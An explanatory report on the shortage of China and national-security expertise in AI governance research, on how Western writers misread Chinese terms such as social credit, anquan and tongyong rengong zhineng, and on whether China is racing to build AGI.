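# China expertise and national-security knowledge in AI governance research

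## What expertise is missing, and how scarce it is

AI governance researchers study the laws, policies, institutions and agreements that should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. They work at universities, think tanks, AI companies and nonprofit organisations. Some of their questions are domestic, such as which tests a company should run before it releases a model. Many of the largest involve another country, usually China. Whether the United States could safely slow its own AI companies depends on how fast Chinese companies are moving and what the Chinese government wants from them. Whether an international agreement on AI would last depends on whether each party could catch the other cheating.

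Specialists in other fields have worked on similar questions for decades. China scholars study how Beijing makes policy and how much of it local officials carry out. Arms-control specialists know from work on nuclear and chemical weapons what inspectors can and cannot find out, and intelligence analysts judge a rival's plans from thin evidence. Critics often complain that AI governance researchers make claims on all these subjects without the training. How fair this complaint is depends on what training each claim requires and how many people have it.

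### The kinds of knowledge at issue

China expertise here means the ability to read and speak Chinese and knowledge of China's politics, policymaking and industry, usually gained partly in the country. National-security knowledge means working knowledge of deterrence (preventing an action by a credible threat), arms control, intelligence and the government bodies that practise them. A person may have only part of either. For example, a fluent reader of Chinese may not know how a ministry drafts a rule, and a veteran of missile talks may never have worked with an intelligence analyst.

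A researcher who reads Chinese can read laws, speeches and technical papers in the original, while a colleague who does not must rely on what others chose to translate and how they worded it. Someone who knows Chinese policymaking can tell which body stands behind a document, whether it binds anyone, and whether lower-level officials are likely to act on it. Knowledge of Chinese industry lets a researcher judge whether a company has the chips, money and engineers to do what it has announced. A person who has worked on arms control can tell which promises in a draft AI agreement the parties could check and which they would have to take on trust. Someone who knows intelligence work can read an agency's published assessment and separate what the agency observed from what it inferred.

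The first two of these differ more than they seem to. Yuen Yuen Ang, a professor at Michigan, explained the difference to Congress in 2022, in testimony that Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad quote at length in an essay of that year on the Effective Altruism Forum. Collecting and translating Chinese documents is tedious, she said, but the hardest task is "having the contextual knowledge to interpret them". Her example was "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality. Someone who read only the speeches might take it for a finished plan. Ang thought Xi had not found a way to curb the excesses of capitalism without crushing entrepreneurs, and was urging officials to adapt and experiment because he had no roadmap. She added that analysts focus on leaders and their ambitions and mostly ignore the bureaucracy that passes instructions down and carries them out.

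These kinds of expertise also differ in how quickly a newcomer can acquire them. Schneider estimates that learning Chinese to a professionally useful level takes thousands of hours. Industry knowledge can come faster. His example is Saif Khan, a former lawyer with a physics degree who joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Schneider thinks that within two years Khan knew more about semiconductor policy than anyone had published before him. This is one admirer's judgement of one analyst, but it suggests that money can fix some shortages within a couple of years, while a shortage of people who read Chinese well takes much longer.

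### How many people have it

The most closely related figure comes from *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people in the world work full-time on AI governance, and that under 10 per cent of them work on coordination between China and the West. It therefore concludes that about 100 people were doing such work "as of 2021".

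The percentage comes from a count described in a footnote. In October 2021 the organisation looked at the staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI, including affiliates and research fellows, and found that three out of 60 people worked on China-related topics. That is 5 per cent, which is below the stated ceiling, but two more people would have raised the share above 8 per cent. The count is by topic, and someone can work on a China-related topic without reading Chinese, so the number with China expertise could be lower still.

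80,000 Hours has since revised the page to include a 2025 Chinese governance framework, a visa programme that opened in October 2025, and Chinese think tanks "as of 2026", but the head count is still dated 2021. The guess is supposed to be worldwide, though it is based on two Western organisations and the same page lists eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that do AI-related work. A low number also suits the page's argument that the field is neglected and that one more person would therefore do a lot of good. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but it was a rough guess in 2021, from a page whose research 80,000 Hours describes as "a shallow investigation", and AI governance has grown a good deal since.

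*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* tracks the field's growth by counting staff at organisations doing non-technical AI safety work in policy, governance and advocacy. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum counts 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations. The version on LessWrong counts 500 at 49 and estimates growth at roughly 30 per cent a year. Both also include a cruder measure, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar. The author found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were more than 300.

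These numbers don't fit well with the older one. At 30 per cent annual growth, a field that now has 500 people would have had about 175 in 2021, far below "fewer than 1,000". The most likely reason is that 80,000 Hours counted policy practitioners as well as researchers. If the old share of three in 60 still held, about 25 of the 500 would be working on China. This is an extrapolation, not a count, but it suggests that dozens of people work on China, and probably not hundreds.

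For research on China in general, the usable estimate comes from Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. By 2022 he had recorded interviews with more than 250 journalists, academics and policymakers who work on China. In his summary, he estimates that only about 700 people in the United States research any China-related topic for a living outside the government, but in the next sentence he calls the same people "the 600". Further down, he also uses 700 for a different group, academics worldwide outside China whose work reaches Washington.

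Adding up the parts does not settle which group he meant. Schneider lists about 15 senior fellows at the most influential Washington think tanks, two dozen research assistants with at least passable Mandarin, 50 people at federally funded research centres such as RAND, 100 at military universities and perhaps 250 academics. That makes roughly 440, or 540 with the hundred who work for companies and political-risk firms. The figure of 250 academics is also an extrapolation, based on a training programme that has taken 20 scholars every two years for 15 years, or about 150 people in total. Schneider says some of his numbers could be off by a factor of two, so the figure of 700 is better read as a range from 350 to 1,400.

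Even the top of that range is small compared with the numbers in some other policy fields. Schneider estimates that nearly 6,000 economists contribute in some way to debate over the policy of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He counts economists more generously than China researchers, so the real gap is probably smaller.

His breakdown by subject matters more for AI. He estimated that in 2022 there were a dozen people working on decision-making at the top of the Communist Party, 20 on the Chinese military, five on semiconductor policy and maybe five on nuclear policy. The breakdown has no category for AI or for arms-control specialists who have turned to it. A researcher who wanted to know how Beijing might receive an AI treaty modelled on nuclear agreements would naturally turn to that small group of specialists in Chinese nuclear policy.

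Schneider's essay is mostly about a shortage of junior jobs working on China, rather than a shortage of people to fill them. He estimated that think tanks and similar employers had about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26 who wanted to work on China. Candidates often needed an expensive master's degree, then six months or more as an intern, and many who completed both came from wealthy families. One of his reviewers, who had spent almost a decade at a leading think tank, thought that extra money would go to senior scholars and research trips before it reached junior staff. On this account, the field was turning away people it could have trained, and more students of Chinese would not have helped much without funding for junior jobs.

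### The supply of American China specialists

Students may now be in short supply as well, according to *America's China Talent Challenge*, a March 2026 report from the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington nonprofit that promotes academic exchange. An eight-member working group led by the China scholar David Lampton wrote it after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the group travelled to Beijing in December. The group's listed contacts include the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a dozen American universities, China's Ministry of Education and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. A grant from the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work.

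The report is based on consultations, not a survey, and the group's members have spent their careers in China studies, exchange or China policy. It is good evidence of what people in those fields see and fear. Its main forecast is a "critical shortage" of specialists with experience in China within a decade. This is the group's belief about what will happen when today's experts retire, and the report gives no count of experts or retirements. The group did not consult any AI companies. Its findings concern China expertise in general, only a small part of which reaches AI governance.

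The student numbers are firmer. They come from Open Doors, the yearly survey by the Institute of International Education, which counts Americans who study abroad for academic credit. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) gives this series for China:

| Academic year | US students in China |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
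| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

The number of Americans studying in China in 2023/24 was 15 per cent of what it had been five years earlier. Most of those who still go are undergraduates on short programmes, according to USCET, and the drop among postgraduates is steeper. The postgraduate drop matters more than the total because short programmes do not produce specialists. In the same year, 277,398 Chinese students were in the United States, nearly 160 for every American student in China.

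The number of Americans studying in China almost quadrupled in the last year of the table, a rise that the warnings tend to leave out. The pandemic plainly caused some of the collapse, when China shut its borders to nearly all foreign students, and some of that effect is wearing off. But the pandemic cannot explain the rest of the decline, because American students have gone back to other parts of East Asia. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026) reports that 313,824 Americans studied abroad in 2024/25, 5 per cent more than the year before, with record numbers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China ranked thirtieth among their destinations in 2023/24, the year before those records.

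Money is part of the reason. Many of the US government programmes that paid for study in China closed during the pandemic and have not reopened there. USCET names the Fulbright and Boren fellowships, the Critical Language Scholarship, the National Security Language Initiative for Youth and the Peace Corps. Boren is especially relevant because it exists to train people for federal jobs. The careers page of 80,000 Hours still cites it as a programme that prefers applicants to study in China. Beijing offers its own subsidies, but many students are reluctant to take them, and the trips it has promoted since 2023 mostly last one to three weeks.

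Conditions at home have worsened too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026), Rush Doshi and Rosie Levine, who runs USCET and organised its report, write that cuts at the Department of Education have gutted the university centres and language fellowships that the government set up from the 1950s on to teach Americans about other regions. Several states have passed laws that restrict or ban dealings with China, and USCET heard that public universities in those states had cancelled study trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. Many students also believe that time in China will prevent them from getting a security clearance later.

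These figures, however, cover only students at American institutions who go to China. They leave out the large group of people who grew up speaking Chinese, including the 114,043 Chinese graduate students IIE counted in the United States in 2025/26. According to 80,000 Hours, citizenship usually doesn't matter for work on coordination between China and the West unless the job needs a clearance. The AI governance field could hire plenty of people who read Chinese from this group, even if the number of Americans in Beijing stayed close to zero.

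### The case for the restrictions

Some of the reasons governments and universities had for closing these routes are good. The first is the risk of detention. Washington suspended Fulbright in China in 2020 partly because the Chinese authorities might detain participants. Levine and Doshi, who want the programme back, report that the United States now lists two American academics as wrongfully detained after they travelled to China for academic purposes. China has also imposed exit bans, which stop a foreigner from leaving the country, in a small number of prominent cases.

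Espionage is a second concern. Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them, as USCET itself acknowledges. A government that pays for students to go abroad so that they can later work in its national-security agencies has an interest in whether a foreign intelligence service recruits them first.

Research security rules are meant to keep sensitive findings, data and technology from leaking to foreign governments. Universities worry about such leaks most in science and engineering. They also worry that people their scholars interview abroad may face trouble after the scholars leave.

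USCET answers that incidents remain extremely rare and that Chinese scholars are often still keen to host Americans. Both points may be true and still give limited comfort to people who would research AI in China. Most of the Americans who come home safely are undergraduates on short courses, so their experience is weak evidence about the risk to someone who spends a year asking officials and engineers about advanced AI. According to the report itself, the obstacles in China are "designed to impede politically sensitive work", and AI research is hard to present as anything else because both governments treat AI as a matter of national power.

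The USCET report's proposal for research security is also hard to apply to AI governance. It would give scholars in the humanities and social sciences more leeway than those in science and engineering, which is sensible because their work rarely involves sensitive information. AI governance research, however, involves both groups of fields. A study of how Chinese regulators test language models is social science, but the researcher will want to talk to the engineers who build the models.

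Critics of travel to China also argue that students can learn Mandarin just as well, and far more safely, in Taiwan. This is hard to dispute for the language alone, and American students seem to agree. But Taiwan is a weaker substitute for the other parts of China expertise. Students in Taipei don't learn how a provincial government on the mainland responds to an order from Beijing, or which Chinese AI companies are short of chips. Levine and Doshi similarly say that Taiwan cannot replace access to China's own economy, society and culture.

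The main disagreement is over how much of that knowledge requires time in China, and the evidence is thin. USCET holds that study from afar "cannot provide the whole picture". As an example of what being there can offer, Levine and Doshi cite Derk Bodde, the first Fulbright fellow in China, who went to Beijing in 1948 to translate philosophy and wrote a rare eyewitness account of the Communist takeover. Ang, by contrast, told Congress that a vast quantity of Chinese speeches and directives is open to anyone, and that scholars who read them closely could already improve on current analysis. The two positions are partly compatible, since a person may need some years in the country before the documents make sense. But the first supports funding fellowships in Beijing, while Ang's supports paying people to read for years, much of which they could do in Washington or London.

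The United States cannot reopen China by itself, because Beijing controls the visas and the archives. Levine and Doshi therefore proposed a bargain on 23 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington. The two leaders would name particular programmes, including Fulbright and Boren, as results of the summit, and Xi's public support would signal to his security services that they should leave the participants alone. As a precedent, Levine and Doshi cite IREX, a formal exchange board that the United States set up in 1968 and that sent generations of American scholars to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The protection would be implicit, however, and a student who relied on it would have no remedy if the security services ignored Xi's signal. Levine and Doshi recognise this weakness and suggest that Trump also press Xi privately for formal assurances.

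## How Western debates read three Chinese terms: social credit, safety and general AI

Three common terms in Western writing about Chinese AI policy have misled readers, either because of how they were translated or because context was missing. Many people in the West mistakenly believe that China's "social credit system" gives every citizen a score. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the same official sentence can be read as a warning about runaway AI or a plan for tighter control. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something much more ordinary.

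### Social credit

China's social credit system is fragmented, makes little use of digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. In the popular account, however, an algorithm uses cameras and internet surveillance to give each citizen a single score that determines what they may do. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, collected examples of this account in *China's social credit score* in 2022 and replied that no such score exists. His examples came from parliamentary debates in Europe and from online commentary, and one claimed that anyone whose score dropped to 950 would be "subject to re-education".

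Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who founded the website China Law Translate, had explained the legal side three years earlier in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019). He divided social credit into three parts. The first is financial credit reporting of the kind lenders use in many countries. The second is law enforcement, in which regulators in each industry blacklist serious offenders and other agencies have agreed to penalise the same people and companies. A firm on the food regulator's blacklist, for example, may struggle to get a licence to trade securities. The third is moral education, which promotes honesty and integrity. Daum found no mention of a social credit score in the 2014 plan that launched the system, or in any other high-level legal document. Even the notorious ban on buying plane tickets came almost entirely from one blacklist, which the courts keep for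 people who refuse to comply with a judgment.

The popular account had some basis. In late 2016 the State Council, China's top government body, said it would explore a "personal integrity score management system", and some cities had already started pilots. According to Brussee, Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Official media criticised many of the pilots. By 2019 the central government had made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise people, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that pilots that went beyond the law had either ended or become voluntary.

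The specialists disagree on some details. Daum wrote that local schemes deducted points only for breaches of legal obligations, which is hard to reconcile with Brussee's account of petitions in Suining. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, counts local systems in 19 of about 330 cities, less than 6 per cent, and describes them as combining rewards with punishments. Its researchers studied one they call Meritown, a national model that tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other. Some Chinese citizens have therefore lived under a scheme that scored their daily conduct, but Daum reported that even the most prominent schemes mattered so little that most citizens had never heard of them.

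Chinese officials also describe the social credit system as fragmented. A 2024 study guide from two party publishing houses, published in English by Interpret: China as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, lists problems including rules that differ from place to place and agencies that do not share enough data.

The popular account nevertheless seems to have influenced European lawmaking. In its draft rules on AI, the European Commission proposed to prohibit "AI-based social scoring for general purposes done by public authorities". Brussee wrote in *China's digital paradox* that the Commission "appeared inspired" by Western depictions of the Chinese system. He inferred this without citing anyone who worked on the draft, but the speeches he later collected make it plausible. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring.

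The ban is defensible without the myth, because legislators can reasonably prohibit a practice that no government has yet adopted nationwide if it would do harm and someone might try it. The Chinese pilots show that officials do try it. Brussee points out that China itself has pledged at the United Nations to ban the use of AI for social scoring. But legislators cannot justify the ban by arguing that Europe must outlaw what China already does to its whole population, because China does not do this. A ban on AI-based scoring would barely affect the Chinese system, which Brussee describes as almost entirely the work of people and simple digital tools.

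The myth can still damage the debate around the ban. Daum worried that a fictional extreme makes anything milder look acceptable. For example, a European welfare office that scored claimants on a few kinds of behaviour could truthfully say that its system was nothing like the one people imagine China has.

Language played a small part in the error. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* suggests that the Chinese term for credit reporting, *xinyong zhengxin*, often appears in English as "credit scoring". The larger cause was reliance on secondhand reports. The correction was available early, in English and for free. Daum was already known as a "consistent critic" of the coverage when China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018) came out, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University later called the reality "far more prosaic". Brussee still had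 to make the same correction in 2022, so the main problem must have been that people repeating the story had not looked for translations or experts, rather than a lack of them.

### Anquan: safety or security

Chinese uses one word for both safety and security. In English, safety is protection from harm in general, as in aviation safety, while security usually implies an attacker, as in airport security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gives these examples and adds that English is unusual in making this distinction.

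"AI safety" often refers to the danger that advanced systems will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. "AI security" suggests protection against hackers and, in China, also "content security", which means keeping models from producing text that the authorities forbid. The Chinese word *anquan* covers all of these meanings, as Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, has explained, so translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". A translator at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, wrote in a note on a draft Chinese AI law that the word could mean either and that the choice had been made case by case.

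Even a competent translator's choice of words can obscure a document's subject. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper, people have worried about the "security issues" of AI since Isaac Asimov proposed his laws of robotics in 1942. An AI governance researcher would call those safety issues, and might skip a document with "AI Security" in its title.

The most closely studied example dates from July 2024. The party's Central Committee ended its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy, with a long decision that mentions AI in more than one place. One clause called for a *rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*: word for word, an "artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision-and-regulation system". The party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".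 Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gives a more literal translation, and changing one word of it produces a second:

- Establish an AI *safety* supervision and regulation system.
- Establish an AI *security* supervision and regulation system.

Someone who reads only the first version may conclude that China's leaders have come to share the fears of Western AI scientists. The obvious next step would be for governments to hold talks and invite Chinese experts to help test dangerous models. The second version suggests that Beijing wants firmer control over AI companies and what their models produce. On that reading, talks about "safety" might only make censorship look respectable. Contributors to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site, draw a similar conclusion from other evidence. They argue that the Chinese government's definition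 of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing, and they want democracies to keep politically filtered models out of public procurement.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, noted that the clause appears in the decision's part on national security, under "public security governance", after food and drug safety and the control of biological risks. AI-generated content is mentioned briefly in a different section. From this he concluded with confidence that the leaders did not have content in mind, and that they seemed to mean large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

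Elsewhere in the same decision, the context makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. The word means safety when applied to food and security when applied to supply chains. The party's study guide explains supply-chain security partly as the ability to keep working under blockade.

Sheehan could not tell from context which AI risks the leaders meant, and official commentary differed. An explainer issued with the decision referred to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models, which is much closer to the Western sense of AI safety. In an interview summarised in *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), spoke of leaked personal information, intellectual property violations and fake information.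 Fake information is a matter of content, which Sheehan had ruled out. The CAC polices the internet, so Zhuang's answer may reflect its priorities more than the leadership's, but the agency is also one of the bodies that would carry out the policy.

Official English translations do not settle whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security" either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the party's translators wrote "safety" in 2024, whereas official versions of some earlier documents had "security". The change may have been a deliberate signal to foreign readers, but usage soon became inconsistent. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a framework for governing AI *anquan*. The English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* but has a section on "safety and security risks". Xinhua, the state news agency, headlined its report *China releases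 security governance framework concerning AI* (2024).

The risks listed in TC260's framework help to explain why neither "safety" nor "security" fits. According to Alex Colville's *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024), they include the possibility that AI might one day compete with humans for control, along with false answers from chatbots, leaks of state secrets, threats to "ideological security" and attempts by other countries to block China's access to the AI supply chain. Using "safety" throughout a translation would make the committee sound like Western AI safety researchers, while using "security" would obscure the risk about control, which those researchers care about most.

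The rules officials enforce are better evidence than either translation. The framework was not binding, and Colville compared it to a wish list. By contrast, companies had to register public chatbots with the government, and according to Concordia the tests for registration dealt with content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. At the start of 2025, an official list of risks included loss of control, but the binding rules were mostly about other things. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

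The usual error with *anquan* is therefore to take a single English word as proof of a policy, when a Chinese reader of the original would also have to look at the surrounding text. Specialists who read Chinese have corrected this mainly by not settling on one meaning too early. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and CSET's translator warned readers in a note. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University took another approach, with each side compiling its own list of definitions. Brookings published the American list as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

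### Tongyong rengong zhineng: AGI or general-purpose AI

In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, held its quarterly meeting on the economy. The readout, an official summary and often the only public record of such a meeting, contained one sentence on AI. The Politburo wanted officials to attach importance to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, build an "innovation ecosystem" and attach importance to preventing risks.

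The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *tongyong*, meaning "general" or "in common use", with *rengong zhineng*, meaning "artificial intelligence". Fynn Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators have rendered it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The difference matters because AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, while general-purpose AI may only mean a model that can do many different jobs, as ChatGPT already could in 2023.

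Much of the English-language coverage translated the Chinese term for general AI as "AGI". According to the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, China's leaders had publicly expressed concerns about AGI. A later South China Morning Post article also used "artificial general intelligence" in its translation of the sentence. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* suggested that this was the first time "AGI" had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping.

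Readers can draw opposite policy conclusions from the AGI translation. Those who stress the first half of the sentence can conclude that Beijing has entered a race to build AGI and the United States must win it, while those who stress the second half can conclude that Beijing is worried about AGI and might agree to limits. Neither conclusion follows if the term is translated as "general-purpose AI". The Politburo would then have been telling officials, five months after the release of ChatGPT, to help Chinese companies build something similar and keep it under control.

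Later events mostly fit the more modest reading. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued two plans with *tongyong rengong zhineng* in their titles. Heide summarises them as largely about getting computing power and training data to teams building large models. But the city also wanted research into other routes to general AI, and into "intent alignment", or making AI do what people intend. The state-run *Economic Daily* defined the Politburo's term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This describes more than a chatbot, but it lacks the comparison with human ability that is central to most English definitions of AGI.

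William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who analyse Chinese science and technology at CSET, argued in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the distinction is a myth. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, they said, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed its Chinese equivalent. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team also studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They concluded that both sides are talking about the same end goal.

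This is good evidence that many Chinese AI specialists mean AGI when they use the phrase. It is weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose sentence did not include "AGI" in parentheses. Later speakers may not use a phrase in its original sense, and officials in 2023 could easily have picked this one up from the excitement over ChatGPT. In the interview, Hannas and Chang did not say how many of their documents came from the party or the government and how many came from scientists.

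CSET's translators have not always followed their colleagues. Their version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an article about the Chinese AI expert of that name, translates the phrase as "general purpose" AI. Yet Zhu was arguing that China should pursue several paths to it at once, including modelling human cognition, so he evidently had more in mind than a versatile chatbot. The translation probably understates his ambition, though "AGI" may be too strong a term for what the Politburo intends.

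The dispute returned in March 2026, when China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030. One line encourages work on several AI technologies and the exploration of paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, Johanna Costigan argued for the translation "general-purpose" because "general" in the Chinese term refers to the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. In the same collection, Paul Triolo wrote that the plan called for exploring "artificial general intelligence". Costigan was one of the collection's two editors, and it printed both translations without comment.

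Even people who agree on the term "AGI" disagree about when it entered national policy. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* had already traced China's stated intent to build AGI to a 2017 plan.

The AGI translation is easier to defend for the 2026 plan than for the 2023 readout. The same line of the plan separately encourages work on AI agents and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. By 2026 Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose chatbots, so the government had little reason to explore paths towards them. Costigan herself took the word "pathways" to mean a longer-term goal. Officials may well have used the same phrase for ChatGPT's successors in 2023 and for something more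 distant in 2026.

Non-specialists soon had the same argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* presented the line as a commitment to AGI. One commenter replied that "general-purpose" was the better translation, but after some discussion called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous" and was reluctant to conclude anything from a machine translation alone.

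*Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", and fluent readers of Chinese disagree about which is meant, so neither translation is simply a mistake. The error is again to ignore context, this time by deriving a national strategy from a single phrase. Heide and Costigan correct readers who assume that the phrase always means AGI, and Hannas and Chang correct those who assume that it never does. Later official texts are a useful check on both. Helen Toner of CSET, writing for DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, found no mention of either general-purpose AI or AGI in the readout.

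## Is China racing to build AGI?

Many American technologists and officials believe that China is racing the United States to AGI, and some have based large proposals on this. If they are right, an American slowdown could hand China the lead, but if not, the United States may be rushing to beat a rival with a different goal. Several people who follow Chinese policy closely think the belief is mostly mistaken, at least about the government. Others who also read the Chinese sources think China is serious about AGI.

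### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea with *Situational Awareness*, his long essay of June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive military advantage. But his claim about China was conditional. He expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort once it understood the stakes, and thought it could then compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He cited China's rapid growth in electricity generation and its progress in making advanced chips as evidence, but these show what China could do if it tried, not that it had started.

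In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI as its first recommendation. The recommendation defined AGI and set out ways to fund American companies, but it did not identify a Chinese programme for them to race against. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

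A 2025 ChinaTalk essay on the supposed race quoted OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI may have had in mind the Chinese State Council's 2017 plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. That plan is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it was racing to build AGI.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, made a different argument in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He thought the supply of chips could decide whether the United States and its allies alone had the most powerful AI or had to share that position with China. This argument holds even if China has no national AGI project, as long as Chinese companies could build such systems if they got the chips.

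These four claims are easy to confuse, but evidence against one may not count against another. Proof that Beijing had no AGI programme in 2024 would refute Helberg but not Aschenbrenner, who was predicting how Beijing would behave later.

### Leaders' statements and plans

ChinaTalk's essay is an invented debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic, both of whom cite real Chinese sources. The believer starts with the 2017 plan and Xi Jinping's statement a year later that AI would profoundly affect the economy, society and international politics. The sceptic replies that Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The government's much-advertised AI "megaproject" had only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

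The Politburo's 2023 sentence on AI used an ambiguous phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which the sceptic interprets by looking at how party media explained it. Party media usually explain a major announcement in the months after it, and an opinion article in the *People's Daily* did so here. It referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted specialised AI with a general-purpose kind that can do many tasks and was still at an early stage. It did not describe a machine that could outthink people. An opinion article cannot prove what the Politburo's 24 members meant, but it is better evidence than the phrase alone, and a reader would need to know how Chinese policymaking works to look for it.

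The way ministries carried out the policy also suggests modest aims. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It described projects to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI, by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 GPUs. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, but the details were largely about health care, government services, city management and autonomous driving.

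The best quotation supporting the view that China is racing to build AGI is more recent. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was in transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. Gao has access to the leadership, and he describes AI development as a race. But he is also a scientist who needs funding for his laboratory, and his article did not commit the government to anything.

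DeepSeek's success that winter gave Beijing an obvious occasion to commit itself. Within weeks, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang, who had reportedly called a meeting to discuss the government's annual work report. The report that followed promised more of "AI Plus", a policy from the previous year for getting other industries to use AI, along with phones and computers with AI built in and wide use of large models. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), AI Plus covers scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care. A related initiative aims to upgrade factories, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry.

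Under AI Plus, provincial officials have clear instructions from Beijing to bring AI into local factories, but they have no comparable instruction to help build superhuman AI. This does not rule out a race, since a government can want hospitals to use AI and also want AGI.

Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI also cite signs of caution. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Those who believe China is racing dismiss this as diplomacy, and they may be right. Baidu's delay in releasing its ERNIE chatbot is stronger evidence because it was costly. The company had a demonstration version in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to allow a release to the general public. However, the delay affected only the release of a product, and a government could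 be strict about what chatbots tell the public while urging laboratories to train stronger models as fast as they can.

### What the companies want

The evidence for a race is much better among Chinese companies. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." ChinaTalk collected similar statements from the heads of three other start-ups. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of researching superintelligence and aiming to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared pursuing it to the Long March, the Communists' gruelling retreat of the 1930s.

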